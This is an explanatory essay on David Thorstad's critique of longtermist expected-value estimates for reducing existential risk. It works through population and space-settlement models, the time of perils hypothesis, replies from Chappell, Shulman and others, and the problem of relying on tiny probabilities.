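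Alexandrie and Eden give a deliberately stylised example. Saving a life with a bed net costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the effect on population is permanent and proportional, and the future has 10^24 lives, then every $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10^11 lives, compared with Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 2 × 10^8 for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their own figure literally, since the model would have to hold indefinitely.

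### Settling the stars

Thorstad also tests a model in which people do fill the available room. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares two ways to spend a million dollars. The short-termist option, N, provides 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The longtermist option, L, adds a small amount p to the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. People then spread out from Earth in all directions, and the value of L is

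p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here t is time in years, s is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light, and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance reached by time t. The value of life on Earth, v_e, is 6 billion healthy life-years a year, and each settled star adds v_s, which is 5% of v_e. The last term, e^(−rt), is the chance of surviving to time t at an annual extinction risk of r. Tarsney sets s at 0.1 and finds that L beats N if r is below 0.000135, or about 1.34% per century.

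Thorstad thinks settlers would stay on each new planet until it became crowded, because they would have little reason to leave sooner. He supposes this would take a thousand years. With stars about five light-years apart, expansion slows to 0.5% of the speed of light. L is now the better option only if annual risk is below 0.0000145, or about 0.145% per century.

If the annual risk of extinction is r, humanity lasts for about 1/r years on average. At a settlement speed of s, it settles out to a distance of roughly s/r in that time, so the volume it settles grows with (s/r)^3. It enjoys the result for a period that also grows with 1/r. The value of settlement is therefore proportional to s^3/r^4, and the break-even risk is proportional to s^(3/4). Cutting the speed by a factor of 20 lowers the break-even risk by a factor of 20^(3/4), or about 9.5.

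Thorstad says that at the old threshold of 0.000135, N is now five hundred times as valuable as L. His formula actually gives a ratio of about 4,900, which makes his point about ten times stronger. The value of settled space falls by a factor of 20^3, or 8,000, but the value of life on Earth doesn't change, so the total falls by a somewhat smaller factor. This calculation uses a density of 2.5 × 10^-5 stars per cubic light-year near Earth, which the working paper swaps with the much lower density outside the galaxy.

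His new speed is harder to defend. Settlers at the frontier will tend to be descended from people who chose to move on, so a small minority who leave early could set the pace of expansion for everyone. Thorstad calls Tarsney's technological assumptions "as optimistic as they come", but Tarsney meant them to be cautious. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney chose the speed of travel, the number and quality of future lives, and the constant risk to be unfavourable to longtermism. A constant risk means that people spread across thousands of stars are as easy to wipe out as people on one planet.

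### Digital minds

These population models all describe humans, who take decades to grow up and often don't want many children. Neither limit necessarily applies to digital minds, which are conscious minds that run as software. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many digital minds each region could support. Thorstad leaves them out of his calculations because nobody knows whether they are possible, how likely people are to create them or how valuable their lives would be. He also expects their populations to grow differently from human ones.

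Thorstad later says that this difference could make digital minds more important. Longtermists already value them because more of them could fit into the same space. He adds that people could program them to value expansion, which would make them far more likely than humans to fill the available room. Greenblatt thinks such a future is quite possible, since some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and he sees no clear group with the opposite aim.

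If they are right, low human fertility is weak evidence of how many minds there will eventually be. Thorstad draws the uncomfortable conclusion that people who value large digital populations may want to put the development and safety of those populations ahead of the safety and well-being of future humans. He leaves readers to judge that conclusion for themselves.

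## Whether a small chance of lasting safety is enough

Thorstad's largest corrections depend on extinction risk staying at 20% or 1% per century. Longtermists mostly reply that they don't have to be confident the risk will fall. Expected value averages over possible futures, so a very long future can raise the average enormously even if that future is unlikely.

### Averaging over possible futures

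Joe Benton gave a numerical example of this reply in July 2023, in a comment on Eevee and Thorstad's forum copy of the first blog post. He supposed that humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries and a one-in-a-million risk in each century after that. The chance of surviving the first ten centuries is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the safe period then lasts a million centuries on average. With Bostrom's 10^9 lives per century, the expected number of future lives is about 3.5 × 10^14.

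Benton then considered a relative cut of 10^-8 in this century's risk. He valued it at about 1.4 million lives, or 70,000 after multiplying by 5%, the lowest probability he would give to a model of this kind. His assumptions actually give less. The absolute cut is 10^-9, the chance of surviving the other nine dangerous centuries is 0.9^9, or 39%, and the safe period holds 10^15 lives, so the gain is

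10^-9 × 0.39 × 10^15 ≈ 390,000 lives

or about 19,000 after the discount. His point survives the slip. If risk stayed at 10% forever, the same cut would be worth ten lives, so a 5% chance of lasting safety makes it about two thousand times as valuable.

Another forum commenter, Vasco Grilo, supposed that risk is 10% per century for three centuries and then roughly zero. Cutting this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points then lowers the cumulative risk by 0.0081 points, most of the original cut. Thorstad agreed that his first two corrections shrink when the period of danger is short. He thought the third might matter more, because people who believe in a safe future also tend to expect a very large population.

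The same averaging can be applied to the biosecurity programme. In the one-century formula, the gain is proportional to 1/r, where r is the risk in later centuries. Someone who is unsure about r should use the average of 1/r. With a 99% chance that later risk is 20% per century and a 1% chance that it is one in 10,000,

average of 1/r = 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 105

The average of r itself is still 19.8%. Putting that figure into the formula would give a future of about five centuries and miss nearly all of the expected value.

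The table gives the dollar cost per life-year under several views about later risk. In each of the last three rows, the remaining probability goes to a risk of 20% per century.

| View of later risk | Average of 1/r | Survey | Laboratory research | Terrorism and war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 20% | 5 | 250 to 10,000 | 62,500 to 3.1 million | 36,000 to 100,000 |
| 1% chance of one in 10,000 | 105 | 12 to 480 | 3,000 to 149,000 | 1,700 to 4,800 |
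| 1% chance of one in a million | 10,005 | 0.12 to 5 | 31 to 1,600 | 18 to 50 |
| 0.001% chance of one in a million | 15 | 83 to 3,300 | 21,000 to 1 million | 12,000 to 33,000 |

In the second row, the programme beats the $100 benchmark only if the risk of a biological extinction this century is above about 0.24%. The higher survey figures exceed that threshold, but the estimates from the other two methods are far below it. The third row reproduces Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original costs, because a 1% chance of a million centuries is worth ten thousand centuries in expectation, or the million years they assumed. They could therefore be 99% sure that risk will stay at 20% and still get the same result.

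These figures are based on the assumption that people who escape a biological catastrophe are as likely as anyone else to reach lasting safety. That may be too optimistic, since people who only just avoid an engineered pandemic could be unusually careless with technology. A commenter on the forum essay *The discount rate is not zero* gives the extreme case, in which preventing extinction this decade delays it by one second. The commenter had seen no quantitative estimate of how much work to prevent extinction raises the chance of an astronomically valuable future.

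### Why risk might fall and stay low

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on existential risk, argued for lasting safety in a comment on the same essay. The essay argues that old threats linger, new ones keep appearing and dangerous technology gets easier to obtain, and it estimates that humanity has an expected 8,200 years left. Shulman thinks there is a better than even chance that risk instead approaches zero within a few centuries, if civilisation survives that long. Greenblatt has since cited the comment as a response to Thorstad's paper, though Shulman was not answering the paper when he wrote it.

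Shulman expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation to stop pandemics. Advanced technology would also let neutral countries get through a nuclear winter, and local production would make economies easier to rebuild. People living around other stars would survive a disaster on Earth. He also expects aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people intend) to block hostile AI and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for as long as anyone wants.

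One reader objected that hostile AI could still pose a risk of 1 to 5% per century. Shulman replied that trillions of aligned systems would already be using the available resources, so a new hostile system would be vastly outnumbered. He put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, excluding the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone could switch off.

These are reasons to think lasting safety is possible, and some are plausible, but they are much weaker evidence for a particular probability. Several depend on the arrival of powerful AI that people can trust, so they would fail together if that went badly. Shulman also needs to answer Thorstad's worry that advancing technology increases risk.

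Shulman adds a result from the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the average rate over long periods approaches the lowest plausible one. Economists have argued about this since 2004, when Christian Gollier pointed out that a different criterion for choosing projects gives the opposite result. That dispute matters less for extinction, because the chance of surviving to a given century is a probability, and calculating expected value requires averaging it over the possible levels of risk.

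A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's earlier paper argued that the time of perils hypothesis is not extremely unlikely, even before considering the technology. The commenter reasoned that risk must have been low for most of the past, since humans are still here. If risk is high now, it will either stay high or come back down, and the commenter saw no strong reason to favour the first. Others replied that risk might oscillate or keep rising with technology. The commenter conceded that this could justify being 90% to 99.9% sure that the hypothesis is false, but not 99.999% sure.

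### The exchange with Chappell

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (October 2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell criticised Thorstad for neglecting this kind of uncertainty. In the abstract of his 2022 paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that high existential risk may count against the claim that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Chappell answers that a hypothesis can be probably false and still have a 1% chance of being true, which is enough if the stakes are high. A critic would have to show that every scenario with very high stakes is vanishingly unlikely, or that equally large bad outcomes cancel the good ones.

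Bentham's Bulldog made a similar argument in December. He supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and, if it is, a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first, which makes preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable. But even a 0.01% chance of 10^52 future people gives an expected 10^48 people, so he thinks the factor of a hundred hardly matters. He adds that a civilisation lasting only ten thousand years might still create enormous value with digital minds.

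Thorstad replied to both of them on his blog later that month. He calls their move the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which longtermists give a doubtful claim a modest-sounding probability without new evidence, then rely on the size of the stakes to support their conclusion. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite heavenly reward is reason enough to believe in God. The standard objection is that one can equally well imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's own example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give it a probability below 10^-100.

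He thinks the time of perils needs the same scrutiny, because the versions behind the largest estimates combine four claims:

- Existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10 to 20% this century.
- It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
- The fall will be by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude.
- Risk will then stay low, without exception, for a million or even a billion years.

Thorstad says it isn't obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-5 or 10^-15.

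Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread the post. He said it explained how expected value works, with 1% as an illustration for readers who roughly share his views, and was never meant to persuade someone who thinks the probability is negligible. Thorstad's very low starting probabilities also seem extreme to him, and he sees no reason why only Thorstad's opponents should have to defend their numbers.

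Chappell is right about the abstract, since Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow from "probably false". But as Thorstad points out, Chappell's principle can't be used to determine whether the probability of lasting safety is 1% or 10^-15. At 10^-5, the biosecurity programme passes the benchmark only near the top of the survey range, and at 10^-15 the chance of safety adds practically nothing.

The carols make a poor comparison, though, because, as one forum commenter pointed out, people generally want to avoid disasters and will work to keep risk low, while nobody is working towards endless carols. Thorstad's four claims also need not be astronomically unlikely in combination. The longtermists he is addressing already accept the first. For the other three to bring the combined probability down to 10^-15, each would need a probability of about 10^-5 even given the ones before it. Thorstad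 says he leaves such figures out of his papers because his arguments there don't support a particular one.

A commenter on Chappell's post objected that giving the time of perils a 10% chance commits you to a tiny risk of extinction in some distant century, which also sounds overconfident. The commenter later withdrew the objection after realising that the expected future is infinite even if risk falls only in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of centuries survived.

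The withdrawal conceded too much. Suppose risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next, one in seven after that, and so on. The chance of surviving N centuries is then 4/(N + 4). Summing this over Bostrom's ten million centuries gives an expected future of only about 58 centuries, compared with four if risk stays at 20%. The sum grows without limit, but extremely slowly. To get an astronomical future within a billion years, longtermists need risk to fall faster than this, or the population to grow a great deal.

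Chappell also applies his principle to cluelessness, the view that we cannot tell whether our actions will make the far future better or worse. He says that if we might be clueless but might also be able to predict a little, only the second possibility should affect our choices. This argument works for someone who can put a precise probability on everything. A commenter replied that many people who believe in cluelessness reject precise probabilities, and on their view a slight reason for one option need not settle the choice.

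### Shedding zeros

Thorstad does not expect any one correction to defeat longtermism. His book manuscript, *Beyond Longtermism*, follows a strategy of "shedding zeroes", in which each argument lowers the longtermist estimate by some orders of magnitude. He told a podcast interviewer that whenever he presents a paper, someone asks whether they could accept his point and still be a longtermist, perhaps giving up eight orders of magnitude for population and nine for the time of perils. He grants that they can often accept each reduction alone, but doubts they can accept all of them and remain longtermists. Doubts about decision theory and competing moral duties would weaken their case further.

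Whether Thorstad's corrections eliminate longtermists' estimated advantage depends heavily on how large that advantage is to begin with. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's best case is $0.125 per life-year, which is 800 times better than the benchmark, or less than three orders of magnitude. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, the same programme starts about forty orders of magnitude ahead of bed nets, and Thorstad would need many more corrections to close the gap.

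His total also assumes that the discounts are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance of lasting safety and a 1% chance that people settle much of the galaxy. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. But spreading across space is one of Shulman's reasons to expect safety, and people can hardly settle a galaxy unless they survive for a very long time. The chance of both could therefore be close to 1%, which would reduce the longtermist's estimate by a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000.

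Dependence can also weaken the longtermist case. A government strong enough to suppress every dangerous technology might also prevent people from settling other stars. To find out how many zeros are left, someone would have to estimate the chance of each combination directly.

### Relying on tiny probabilities

In the example with a 1% chance that risk falls to one in 10,000, that chance supplies about 95% of the expected future. Anyone who funded the programme on this basis would probably be paying for something that never happens. Ord thinks an interesting critique is possible here. He says Thorstad's arguments challenge the idea that these estimates are typical of how long humanity might last, and so raise the question of whether expected value is the best measure.

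Tarsney had reached a similar conclusion before Thorstad wrote the paper. After allowing for uncertainty in his model, he concluded that longtermism looks robust for people willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but that for everyone else it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious.

Some philosophers and mathematicians have proposed ignoring probabilities below a certain level. Thorstad cites thresholds of about 10^-5 from Condorcet, 10^-6 from Borel and 5 × 10^-16 from Bradley Monton. Greaves and MacAskill reply that society can clear such thresholds, since a billion dollars of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. Thorstad answers that preventing the catastrophe is only the first step, and that each further doubtful claim lowers the probability of the astronomical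 benefit.

At the highest survey estimate, the biosecurity programme has a 2 × 10^-4 chance of preventing extinction. If the chance of lasting safety afterwards is 1%, the programme has a 2 × 10^-6 chance of securing the long future. That is below Condorcet's threshold for ignoring small probabilities and just above Borel's. If the chance of lasting safety were 10^-5, the result would be above only Monton's threshold. Thorstad is sympathetic to acting on tiny probabilities, so this objection will mostly appeal to people who are less sympathetic to it than he is.

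### How longtermists responded

Thorstad suggests that the three overlooked factors are a sign that there are others. Mathers replies that Thorstad was looking for errors that make the estimates too high, and probably hasn't looked as hard for errors that make them too low. Thorstad's own calculations contain at least one error of the second kind, because they use a fixed later risk, which leaves out the small chance of a very long future. In the 99% to 1% example, that omission lowers the programme's calculated value by a factor of about 21.

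Ord also objected to the word "mistakes", because he thought the dispute over Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate was about which assumption is more plausible.

In May 2025, Mathers asked on the forum whether any leading effective altruist organisation, or at least a leading longtermist, had given Thorstad anything like an official response. He thought it pointless to invite serious criticism and then mostly ignore it, especially when some organisations still rely partly on longtermist arguments to decide what to fund.

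The economist Philip Trammell, who knows Thorstad well, said that as far as he could see, others had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism before Thorstad wrote them. He thought that people who knew the literature therefore saw nothing new to answer, and that newcomers assumed nobody had an answer. He later added that by the time Thorstad's arguments had spread, and some new ones had appeared, most of the few people working on the case for longtermism had moved on, mainly because of fast progress in AI.

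Trammell's example was a different paper, *The Scope of Longtermism*, in which Thorstad argues that in most decisions we can't find an option whose long-term benefits outweigh everything else. Trammell replies that anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to asteroid monitoring, which on Greaves and MacAskill's figures does more than twice as much good in the long term as the best health charity does in the short term. Other commenters objected that asteroid monitoring isn't what most longtermists fund, and that it is worth less if AI is likely to end humanity first.

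That reply does little to answer "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", which disputes the size of the future that Greaves and MacAskill's figures depend on. Tarsney's treatment of uncertainty may be a better early answer, but he didn't consider falling fertility, and his conclusion leaves longtermists with the problem of tiny probabilities.

Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog replied in blog posts later in 2025. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post found its argument plausible but thought it changed the case for longtermism. Longtermists used to say that dangerous technology threatens a vast future. Now they also have to say that the same technology, used well, could remove almost all other risk, and that people would then create a very large population. The commenter thought many people, including funders, would find this case less attractive, and knew of almost no serious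 expected value model of a longtermist project that accounted for these complications.
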